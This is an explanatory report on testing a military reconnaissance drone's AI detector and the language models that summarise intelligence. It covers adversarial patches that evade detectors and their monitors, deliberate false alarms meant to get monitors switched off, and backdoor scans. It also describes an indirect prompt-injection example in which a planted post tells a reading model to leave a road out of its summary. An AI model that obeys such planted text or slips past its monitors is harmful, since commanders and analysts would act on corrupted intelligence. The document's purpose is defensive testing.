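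In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this approach against ten published methods of detecting adversarial inputs and defeated all ten. Their attacks used small pictures and could change every pixel, so they do not show that a painted pattern could defeat all the drone's monitors. An attacker who must evade several unrelated checks at once may also have to accept a weaker pattern. But testers still have to try patterns computed to evade the monitors, since an opponent who captures a drone may find the monitors in its storage.

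The opponent can also set off the monitor deliberately. Bright tarpaulins along every road could cause so many warnings that the unit raises the threshold or switches the monitor off. A red team should therefore have a separate task of causing false warnings with as few resources as possible, and testers should record how the unit responds after several days of them.

### Switching to a simpler function

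In a runtime-assurance design, a monitor switches the system from a complex function to a simpler one that engineers can check thoroughly. Lui Sha described the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). For example, an aircraft might use an advanced controller until the monitor detects that the aircraft is close to a dangerous state, then switch to a less efficient basic controller that keeps it stable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance and adversarial testing, among other methods.

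The design is harder to apply to reconnaissance because there may be no safe output. An aircraft can fly level while its crew works out what went wrong, but an empty map can mislead a commander as badly as a false one. After a warning, the drone could mark the road as unsearched, send the analyst a still image, and flag every warm or moving object without trying to identify it. This fallback would produce more false alarms than the detector, but it could use ordinary code instead of the kind of neural network that an adversarial patch is designed to confuse.

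Suppose, as before, that the detector misses 60 per cent of patched trucks and the monitor warns on three-quarters of those misses. If the fallback then fails to mark 30 per cent of the trucks it has to search for, the complete system misses:

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.285

The first product is the share of trucks that the detector missed without a warning from the monitor, and the second is the share that the fallback missed after a warning. The miss rate falls from 60 to 28.5 per cent. If the opponent redesigns the pattern so that the monitor warns on only a tenth of the detector's misses, the miss rate rises to almost 56 per cent and the fallback makes very little difference.

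Testers have to base the fallback's 30 per cent figure on trials with the kind of trucks that set off the monitor, not ordinary trucks. Those that set it off may be parked under nets with their engines off. Testers should also look for causes that disable the detector and the fallback together. For example, a laser that dazzles the colour camera affects both if the fallback looks for movement in the same video.

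The switch to the fallback needs its own tests. Testers can force the monitor to give a warning at random moments and time how long the fallback takes to start. If the monitor's score hovers around the threshold, the system may switch back and forth several times a second, so engineers often require a period without warnings before it returns to normal. Testers can also stop the monitor completely to check that the system doesn't mistake the lack of warnings for normal operation.

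The extra software also has to fit into the 13 milliseconds or so that the detector leaves free for each image. A 5-millisecond monitor and a 10-millisecond fallback would need 15 milliseconds, so the drone would start skipping images if it ran everything in sequence. Starting the fallback only after a warning saves time but leaves a gap in the search while the fallback starts.

All these trials should include passes with the radio link cut, because a warning may never reach the analyst. The drone should store the warning and the images, and the map should show by itself that its information is getting old. If the map still shows a truck as current 60 seconds after the last message, a truck moving at 10 metres a second could be 600 metres from its symbol. Testers can cut the link at random moments, including just after a warning, and measure how long the analyst keeps treating the old picture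 as current. They should then restore the link and check that stored detections are labelled with the time the drone made them, not the time they arrived.

### Testing the analysts

Good software and good analysts can perform poorly together. In the 2024 Army evaluations, Maven scored 60 per cent and human analysts 84 per cent, but nobody appears to have published a figure for the two together. Suppose those percentages were the shares of vehicles that each found. If the analysts searched all the imagery and added whatever Maven found, and Maven's misses were independent of theirs, the team would find 94 per cent. If the analysts looked only at vehicles that Maven had marked, and recognised 84 per cent of those, the team would find only 50 per cent, fewer than either alone.

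Attacks on the detector do the most damage when analysts work in the second way, so testers have to watch how analysts use the system under pressure, which may differ from the procedure in the manual.

The workload in a trial should be realistic. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three tasks in a flight simulator, one of which was to watch over an automatic engine monitor. The volunteers caught far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all of its failures. A trial in which an analyst has only one video to watch could therefore give much too favourable a result. An opponent can also add to the workload, for instance by putting out a dozen decoys just before the real convoy moves.

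How often attacks appear in the trial can also affect how many the analyst misses. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Analysts who see an attack on every second pass of a trial will be looking for the next one, but in the field they may not have seen one for months.

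Realistic trials also take many hours because attacks are rare. Suppose 20 analysts each watch 200 passes, one a minute, and 1 per cent of the passes include an attack. The trial takes 67 hours of analysts' time and yields only 40 attacked passes. If the analysts miss 12 of them, the estimated miss rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 16 to 44 per cent. With attacks on half the passes, the same hours would yield 2,000 attacked passes and a much narrower interval, but the estimated miss rate would probably be too low. Testers could use frequent attacks to compare two screen designs and rare ones to estimate how many attacks analysts would miss in the field.

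Analysts should not know beforehand that the trial is about deception. They can agree to take part in a test of the map and learn the full purpose afterwards. Some should see only symbols on the map, some the cropped image behind each detection, and some the full video. If the groups with images notice no more attacks than the group with symbols, sending the images uses link capacity without helping against this kind of attack. Testers must also count the real vehicles that analysts reject as suspected decoys, because a unit that has just learned about adversarial attacks may start to doubt every detection.

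There is little written guidance on such trials. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. Its autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would cover a drone that flies itself but not the map on which the analyst reads the drone's detections. Sofia and colleagues propose to begin adversarial testing and trials of jamming-resistant links in 2026 and 2027, but not to validate the whole loop with human operators until 2029 and 2030. That order suits a large programme that has to build the technology first. The illustrative drone's testers can start with recorded video and a few analysts as soon as the detector works, while the designers can still change the screen.

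### When a language model writes the report

The report that reaches a commander draws on the analyst's detections, patrols, intercepted messages and news items. Units have begun to use language models to summarise the sources other than the detections. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a Pacific deployment on which Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and identify local threats.

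A summary can be wrong because the model invented something, because a source was false, or because somebody hid an instruction in a source. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes what seems to be an error of the first kind, in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report that circulated during the Iran war in spring 2026 claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it.

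CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked at the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

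Homeland Security News Wire says the ship was bound for Iran, but NDTV notes that CNN did not specify its destination or cargo. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. US Central Command and the Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment, so the four sources are the only basis for the account. None of the retellings of CNN's report mentions an opponent planting the error.

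The format of the report may have mattered as much as the chatbot's mistake. Readers are more likely to question a hesitant note from one analyst than the same claim in a standard report, which looks as if somebody has already checked it. CNN's sources also said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to work quickly, that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools, and that no single standard existed for checking the output. Those are officials' impressions, but a trial could test them by giving analysts the same false claim as rough notes and as a finished report, and comparing how often they ask for the source.

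To measure invented content, testers can give the model reports whose contents they know and trace every statement in the summary to a source. They should count serious errors separately, because an overall accuracy score doesn't reflect how serious an error is. A summary of 50 statements is still 98 per cent accurate if its only error is to turn machine parts into nuclear components.

To test how the system handles false sources, testers can add a forged patrol report that contradicts two real ones. A good summary would mention the disagreement and attribute each claim to its report. If the model blends all three into one confident sentence, the analyst has no chance to notice the conflict. Such forgeries are becoming easier to make because, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, AI can produce fake images and documents in large numbers.

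### Hidden instructions

Language models receive both their instructions and their source material as text, and can confuse the two. An opponent who expects a unit to collect local social-media posts could exploit this through indirect prompt injection, for example by adding a line to a post that tells any model reading it to leave the northern road out of its summary. The opponent only has to guess what the model will read, and doesn't need a camera or a captured drone, unlike with a painted pattern.

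The attack may work only occasionally, so a few trials are not enough. If an instruction succeeds in 2 per cent of runs, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no success. A headquarters that produced 200 summaries a day from material containing the instruction would still get about four corrupted ones. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 300 runs without a success to conclude that this one instruction's success rate is below 1 per cent.

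Checking the sources for odd formatting gives little protection. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that text can pass every check on its format, type and length and still change what the model does. A safer design limits what the model can affect. For example, ordinary code could count the trucks on the drone's map and list them beneath every summary. If the model obeyed the hidden line, its summary would visibly disagree with the list.

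The problem grows when the model acts as an agent that chooses its own steps, searches databases, uses other software and may remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether existing methods could support such promises. They concluded that agents weaken all eight of the assumptions they identified behind these methods, including that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that repeated trials sample a stable process.

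An agent that chooses its own sources for an intelligence summary also determines what an attacker can reach. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea decides which sensors to query based on the gaps it detects, so the completeness of the picture partly depends on the system under test. If testers add fog and the agent responds by opening different databases, they cannot tell whether the fog or the new sources caused a worse result. They could run each scenario once with live searching and once with a fixed set of documents, and compare the results.

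The final answer also may not show how the agent reached it. An agent could count trucks correctly after opening a file it had no authority to read, or after following a planted link that happened to do no harm this time. Testers therefore need a log of every source and tool the agent used, and should grade the steps as well as the answer. Because each step depends on the one before, an early error can spread through the rest of the run. Steps from the same run are therefore not independent trials, just as images of the same truck are not.

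The system's memory can also carry errors forward. In a second version of the maritime scenario, the officer coming on watch inherits a mix of the system's guesses and what the sensors observed. An opponent who inserted a false ship on Monday might still benefit from it on Friday, when nobody remembers where it came from. Testers can plant a false report, remove it after a day, and check later summaries for traces of it.

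The paper is a review with invented scenarios, so it does not measure how often these failures happen. It does not cover older kinds of machine learning, such as the drone's detector, or language models that answer a single question and keep no memory. It names human supervision as one of the eight weakened assumptions but does not assess how to test it.

Units with poor links may run a small language model locally. The American company EdgeRunner AI tested one against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests. The models answered questions drawn largely from military documents, and another language model graded the answers. On a set of 142 questions about cyber operations, the small model made an estimated 39 per cent more errors at the medium setting,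 with a standard error of 56 points. FitzGerald and colleagues count this as a tie, but the set was too small to show either that one model was better or that the two were equally good. Questions about doctrine also do not test how the model would treat a forged patrol report.

### A test harness for the complete chain

Testing cameras, software, links and people together takes a lot of equipment. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a test harness. A test harness is software that runs a system through set scenarios, introduces faults and attacks, and records the results in the same form each time.

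Michael Peck of Defense News reports that the harness should accept any developer's AI without favouring particular designs or vendors. It should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and let experts assess the workload. It has to simulate stress and failing networks repeatably, and run automated attacks, including adversarial prompts. It should also break complex abilities into small measurable tasks and define what counts as a good score. The request appears to be aimed mainly at language models and agents, so a unit testing the drone with such a harness would probably have to add painted trucks and decoys itself.

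For the drone, the harness could replay recorded colour video, thermal video and navigation data through the real on-board computer, delay or cut a simulated radio link, and show the output on an analyst's screen. Testers could then repeat the same pass with a different patch, tracking rule or analyst. Recorded video cannot change when the analyst asks the drone to turn its camera, so testers would still need some live flights, enough to check that the replayed passes give similar results.

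The harness should record where in the chain each truck disappears. The figures below are invented for 200 passes over patched trucks.

| Stage | Trucks remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds the truck in at least one image | 170 | 30 |
| The tracker confirms it | 130 | 40 |
| It reaches the map in time | 118 | 12 |
| The analyst accepts it as real | 106 | 12 |
| The written summary gives it correctly | 101 | 5 |

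The detector missed only 15 per cent of the trucks completely, but almost half never reached the commander. The tracker lost the most, 40 trucks, so the developer might relax its rule from three images in five to two in five. Even if that recovered all 40, the later stages would probably lose some of them. At the rates in the table, about 132 trucks would reach the summary instead of 101. The looser rule would also let more false vehicles onto the map, and the testers would have to rerun the analyst trials to see whether the extra work made the analysts miss more real ones.

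## Deciding whether to field the system and when to retest

After testing, the example drone's owner has flight results, attack results, a backdoor scan, a few proofs and a count of the trucks lost at each stage between the camera and the commander. Someone then has to decide whether that evidence is enough to use the drone, where and for how long. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind the decision as a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it, so a commander who disagrees can point to the step they doubt.

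### The Pentagon's claims-based framework

The 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues starts from the same claim for every AI system, that within its defined scope the system will do what its owner wants, without introducing unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. The developer has to specify each part. For the drone, the scope might be daylight flights over open roads, and the intended outcome might be that trucks reach the analyst's map in time for someone to act. The claim excludes only unacceptable risks because no system is free of risk.

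The work has three phases. In the first, the developer describes the mission and the system, including how people might misuse it, and divides the main claim into smaller ones. The developer also agrees with the reviewers, who will accept or reject the case, on what evidence will be enough. In the second phase, testers assess the system, the developer fixes the problems they find, and testers check the fixes. This cycle repeats until the reviewers accept the main claim. The third phase lasts until the system is retired. During this phase, the system's owner monitors performance, controls which version runs where, investigates incidents, and reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

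Kapusta and colleagues expect this to save time, mainly because developers know in advance what they have to show. Separate offices now review safety, cyber security and ethics, and each may ask for its own tests and reports. Those reviews can also leave some risks untested. For example, a cyber team may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks the mechanical parts, and neither tests the system against an adversarial patch.

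The framework contains no pass marks or test methods and leaves open who should do the work. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

It also defines risk, following a military safety standard, as a combination of the severity and probability of a mishap. Engineers can estimate how often a bearing fails, but the probability that an opponent paints its trucks with a working pattern depends on the opponent, and it rises once the first painted truck evades detection. For the drone, testers can more easily support a conditional claim about what share of trucks will appear on the map if the opponent uses the best pattern the red team found. Intelligence staff can then judge how likely the opponent is to do so.

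### An assurance case for the drone

Suppose the drone's owner wants to claim that, by day and over open roads, the system marks at least 90 per cent of ordinary trucks on the map in time, and at least 70 per cent of trucks that the battalion in the threat model has painted. The results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Restriction on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of ordinary trucks reach the map | 264 of 270 on open roads, 18 of 30 beside trees | No flights at night or over snow | Daylight, no snow; tree-lined roads count as unsearched |
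| At least 70% of painted trucks reach the map | 33 of 40 with the red team's best pattern | A better pattern may exist | Nobody treats an empty map as proof of an empty road |
| At most two false vehicles an hour | 31 in 30 flying hours, but 32 of 40 heated decoys passed as real | Decoys fool both cameras | No strike on the drone's detections alone |
| The supplied detector has no backdoor | Clean scan, complete training records | The scanner misses some backdoors | A second supplier's detector for the most important searches |
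| The analyst hears of any tracked truck that vanishes | Proof of the monitor's code, 100 forced failures | Trucks never detected; cut links | Roads count as unsearched while the link is down |

In the first row, the system found 282 of 300 trucks overall, or 94 per cent, which would meet the pass mark. However, it found only 60 per cent of those beside trees, and the opponent chooses where to park. The owner therefore limits the claim to open roads and tells users to treat other roads as unsearched. Narrowing a claim is quick and honest, but it makes the drone less useful each time. If half the roads in the area run beside trees, the owner may do better to send the detector back for more training.

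In the second row, the system must succeed in at least 33 of 40 passes to show 70 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. That result applies only to the pattern tested, because a failed search for a more effective pattern has no margin of error.

The detector did badly in the decoy test, where inflatable trucks fooled it. A unit can still field the drone if it confirms every target with another source, although this slows its strikes.

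Restrictions work only if people follow them under pressure. The map software can help by shading tree-lined roads as unsearched, which is more reliable than stating the restriction in the operator's handbook. It can also avoid showing a road as clear when the drone last flew over it in the dark.

A commander can use the case to work out how much to rely on an empty map. Suppose intelligence staff put the chance of a column on a certain road at 20 per cent, and the drone then reports nothing there. If the system would have reported the column 98 per cent of the time, the chance that one is there falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the column would be painted and the system reports painted columns 70 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.2 × 0.3/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or 7 per cent. If the opponent has a pattern that the red team never found, and the system reports such columns only 20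 per cent of the time, the chance is still almost 17 per cent, so the commander has learned very little from the flight.

The reasoning in an assurance case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, a similar document, was full of errors. Many of the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The drone's owner should ask someone with no stake in fielding it to look for claims in the assurance case that the evidence does not support.

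### What the rules require

The main American rules for this kind of testing are in Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual sets out a process of planning, preparation, execution, analysis and reporting, with most of the detail on planning.

Planners first assess the risks to the mission to decide how much testing the system needs. Their test strategy must include a model card, a short document on what the model can do and where it fails, and a similar card for the data. It must also explain how testers will evaluate people and machines working together. Testers must help write the supplier's contract so that they get the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters. Without the parameters, they would know less about the drone's model than an enemy battalion that had recovered a crashed drone, and a red team could not use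 white-box attacks.

Before a trial, the test organisations check whether everything is ready. During the trial, they must automate as much as they can, record unexpected results and collect evidence about performance across the whole range of intended use. They must also support safeguards for the fielded system, such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. The manual's rules on independent test data and compressed models are part of the same process, but the manual sets no pass mark.

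The manual applies to systems the Pentagon buys through any of its acquisition routes. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's detector did. It does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) or other advanced types, and the department intends to update it when test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the detector but not the language model that summarises the detector's findings for the commander. An error in the summary can do just as much harm, so the drone's owner has good reason to test both.

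A programme should check that the manual is still current before basing a plan on it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy orders its AI office to align existing AI guidance with a policy of speed, and the office that issued the manual has since lost most of its civilian posts.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. British defence projects already had to produce safety cases, so the form of argument is familiar there. However, a safety case concerns harm, so a detector that misses half the trucks could still pass. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The European Defence Agency published a non-binding white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025.

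### The case for speed

The strategy is a memorandum from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and security approvals, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Three days later, he said in a speech that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

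Hegseth had made a similar argument about weapons in general. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025 (Military Times, 2026). One could also argue that delay leads to deaths because soldiers keep using their existing equipment during testing, though the memorandum does not make this argument.

Suppose four enemy columns a month cross the unit's area. Its scouts spot half of them, and the drone would spot 80 per cent. If the unit goes without the drone during a six-month test programme, it will miss about seven more columns than it would with the drone. If some of those columns attack, the delay will lead to deaths that test reports won't include.

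The comparison changes if the opponent adapts. Suppose the unit fields the drone immediately and reassigns its scouts, and the opponent soon finds a pattern that cuts the drone's success rate to 30 per cent. Over the next six months, the unit would miss about five more columns than its scouts alone would have missed. Keeping the scouts while the unit learns to use the drone would avoid most of that loss, which makes early use much easier to justify.

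The strategy also calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Field use is probably the best way to discover that the map is confusing, that the drone's processor overheats or that a local type of tractor sets off false alarms, because operators notice these problems and complain about them. They are least likely to report the failures an opponent most wants, such as a truck that the detector missed, because they don't notice them. Quick feedback can therefore make a system more pleasant to use without making it any harder to deceive.

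Running the drone alongside existing methods would provide some of that experience at less risk. The unit flies the drone on real missions and records its detections, but bases its decisions on scouts and other sources. Staff later compare the drone's detections with what those sources reported. If other sources establish that ten columns passed and the drone found eight, its estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 44 to 97 per cent. The sample comes from real opponents, but it is small and omits any column that fooled every source.

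### New models within 30 days

The strategy's best-known target is to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. These are the most capable general-purpose models, which the Pentagon buys from commercial vendors, so the target would not normally apply to a small vehicle detector. It could apply to the language model that writes the commander's summary, the component that Manual 5000.101 leaves out.

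Thirty days may be enough for a prepared team. A test harness with stored scenarios could run thousands of summaries in a weekend. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the Pentagon asked companies in March to propose a harness that can evaluate newly released models. Trials with analysts and the invention of new attacks are harder to speed up.

In June 2026 the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI across the national security agencies. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum's standard for assurance is that a system should be secure, pass tests before deployment, be monitored in use and be easy to cut off if it goes wrong. The memorandum also calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. But War on the Rocks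 points out that it repeats the one-month deadline and doesn't name an office to do the assurance work or provide money for it.

The limits of the waiver board's power are unclear. The board cannot waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapons programmes. A small reconnaissance drone would probably fall outside the law's definition of a major programme, so it would be subject mainly to department policy. Under the manual, the director of operational testing approves exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list, but the strategy appears to let the board waive the same requirements. In its advice to contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the new arrangements to shorten the time available for testing.

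### The state of the test offices

Critics mostly question the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate new systems. War on the Rocks calls the removal of many barriers long overdue, noting that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months. But it objects that the Pentagon removed them without building the means to evaluate the systems, and relies too much on vendor-supplied benchmarks. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

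The most detailed evidence comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report examines the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of new weapons independently of the people who buy them. Military Times reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. It had regained some by January 2026, when GAO counted 45. GAO's table of posts by team adds up to 89 before the cut, so the 126 presumably includes posts that the table leaves out.

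The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. The list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, been cancelled by the Pentagon or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its attention. The fall of 92 therefore doesn't show how many programmes lost oversight because of the staff cuts.

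Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, including electronic warfare. That gap matters for testing a drone, because an opponent may paint a truck to mislead it and also jam its radio. A halted support contract also interrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the armed forces were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

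GAO found that the cuts created a risk, but it did not find a weapon that had failed because of them. Much of its evidence comes from staff who had just lost most of their colleagues. The defence department has offered little in reply. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed, says that by May 2026 the department had still not given Congress an analysis to justify the reorganisation. Both signatories are Democrats and critics of the cuts, but the letter cites GAO's report for this claim.

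The Pentagon has a faster acquisition route, called the middle tier, for prototypes and urgent equipment. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route, and staff feared that the armed services might choose it to avoid testing. A new reconnaissance drone could easily take this route, and its owner would then have to find independent reviewers elsewhere, perhaps in another service's test unit.

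Outsiders have also lost a way to check, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed its public annual reports from its website. According to Military Times, a defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable for adversarial testing, since publishing a pattern that defeats a detector would help an opponent evade it. But a report can include the miss rate without the pattern, and the withdrawn reports were already unclassified.

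The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026), which summarises a second GAO report, from October. Of 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to share lessons between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

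GAO treats speed and testing as compatible. In December 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon involve testers during programme planning, test in short repeated rounds and collect users' views throughout. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, the department had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

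Field experience and early testing both help with ordinary faults, and the two sides disagree less about those than it seems. They differ over how much independent checking a system needs before fielding. The critics have the stronger case on adversarial robustness, because a successful deception leaves operators little to report. This supports keeping skilled red teams and restricting early use. It does not justify six months of tests before every software update, which would leave known weaknesses in service for longer.

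### What should trigger a retest

An assurance case describes one version of the system in one set of conditions. Manual 5000.101 requires each programme's plan for supporting the system in service to state what will trigger new tests after fielding. It lists new sensors, new data and a changing threat as reasons to measure performance again, but lets the programme set the exact triggers. The table lists triggers for the drone as a starting point.

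| Trigger | Evidence in doubt | First retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced detector | Everything measured on the old model | Replay all recordings, compute new attacks, scan for backdoors |
| New compression or processor | The same, plus speed | As above, on the drone's own computer |
| New camera or camera software | Anything that depends on the image | Matched flights with the old and new cameras |
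| New theatre or season | Miss rates, false alarms, field attacks | Flights over local roads and vehicles |
| Captured or missing drone | How long the painted-truck result lasts | Check how fast the unit can replace the detector |
| Newly published attack | The red team's worst result | Try it on stored images, then print and fly it if it works |
| Repeated monitor alarms | Performance in that area | Inspect the images, then fly over known trucks there |

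If an opponent captures a drone, the attack tests remain valid at first, because the red team had the detector file for three weeks. Once the opponent has held the drone for longer than that, the painted-truck result no longer applies. The unit should aim to have a new detector in service before then. If it cannot, it should rely less on the drone until it does, or ask the red team to keep working on the old detector so that the testers have spent at least as long on it as the opponent.

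Camera software updates are easy to overlook because they can seem routine, but a new version might sharpen edges differently and change how an adversarial pattern looks to the detector. Recordings made with the old software can't show this effect, so testers need new flights.

A unit needs a threshold for how many monitor alarms trigger a retest, or it will retest constantly. Suppose a normal flight produces four alarms on average and they occur independently. Ten or more will occur by chance on about 0.8 per cent of flights, so a unit that makes 120 flights a month would see about one such flight a month with nothing wrong. Requiring two such flights over the same area in one week before retesting removes most of these false triggers. An opponent could still set off the monitor deliberately, so the first step is to look at the pictures rather than ground every drone.

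A team that has not decided who will read the monitor's records will not know when these triggers call for a retest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in GAO's October report of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. On three of the ten, officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

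### Choosing a smaller test

If testers ran every test after every update, updates would soon stop. The 380 ordinary, painted and decoy passes in the drone's assurance case take 38 flying hours, and testers would still have to recruit analysts. For most changes, they can instead run a regression test, which repeats part of the earlier programme to check that the change has not broken something that used to work.

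The assurance case helps testers choose which part of the testing to repeat after a change. For each claim, they ask whether the change could affect the evidence for it. A new map symbol cannot change what the detector finds, so the flight results remain valid, but it may change what analysts notice. Retraining the detector does not affect the proof of the monitor's code, but it puts almost all the other evidence in doubt.

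Testers should try to reduce the number of flights and people they need, not the amount of computing. Replaying all 300 ordinary passes through a new detector takes two and a half hours, at 30 seconds per pass, so there is little reason to replay only a sample. Replaying the same passes also gives a fairer comparison than a few new flights, because even a good detector often misses a truck in a short series.

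Recordings of old attacks are less useful, because a retrained detector may resist the old patterns and still fail against a new one. Suppose the retrained detector finds 38 of 40 trucks carrying the old pattern, but a pattern computed for the new model hides 25 of 40. An opponent who captures the new version will compute a pattern for it. Testers therefore need to compute new attacks whenever the detector's parameters change, which they can do in the laboratory in a few hours. They need to print and fly a new pattern only if it works better in the laboratory than the one they flew before.

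Some flights remain necessary because a replay leaves out whatever has changed in the camera, the link or the weather. Testers can fly the conditions in which the old and new versions disagreed, plus 30 passes chosen at random from the other conditions. The random passes take three hours. Testers then replay each new recording in the laboratory. If the replay and the flight give the same result on all 30 random passes, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the rate of disagreement.

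The full set of tests is the better choice when a change alters the conditions the claim covers, as a move from desert to forest does, or when several parts change together and testers cannot separate their effects. A new supplier, a different detector design, a new kind of camera or an unexplained failure in the smaller test also justifies it. Repeating the smaller test until the system passes would hide the fault, because even a weak detector can pass by chance if it is tested enough times.

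Small changes can also add up. If each of ten monthly updates lowers a detector's score by one percentage point, a detector that began at 98 per cent ends the year at 88, below the pass mark, although no single update looked alarming. Testers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one that went through the full test programme, not the previous month's. They should also set a date for the next full programme even if nothing triggers it, because the opponent's methods will change even if the drone stays the same.
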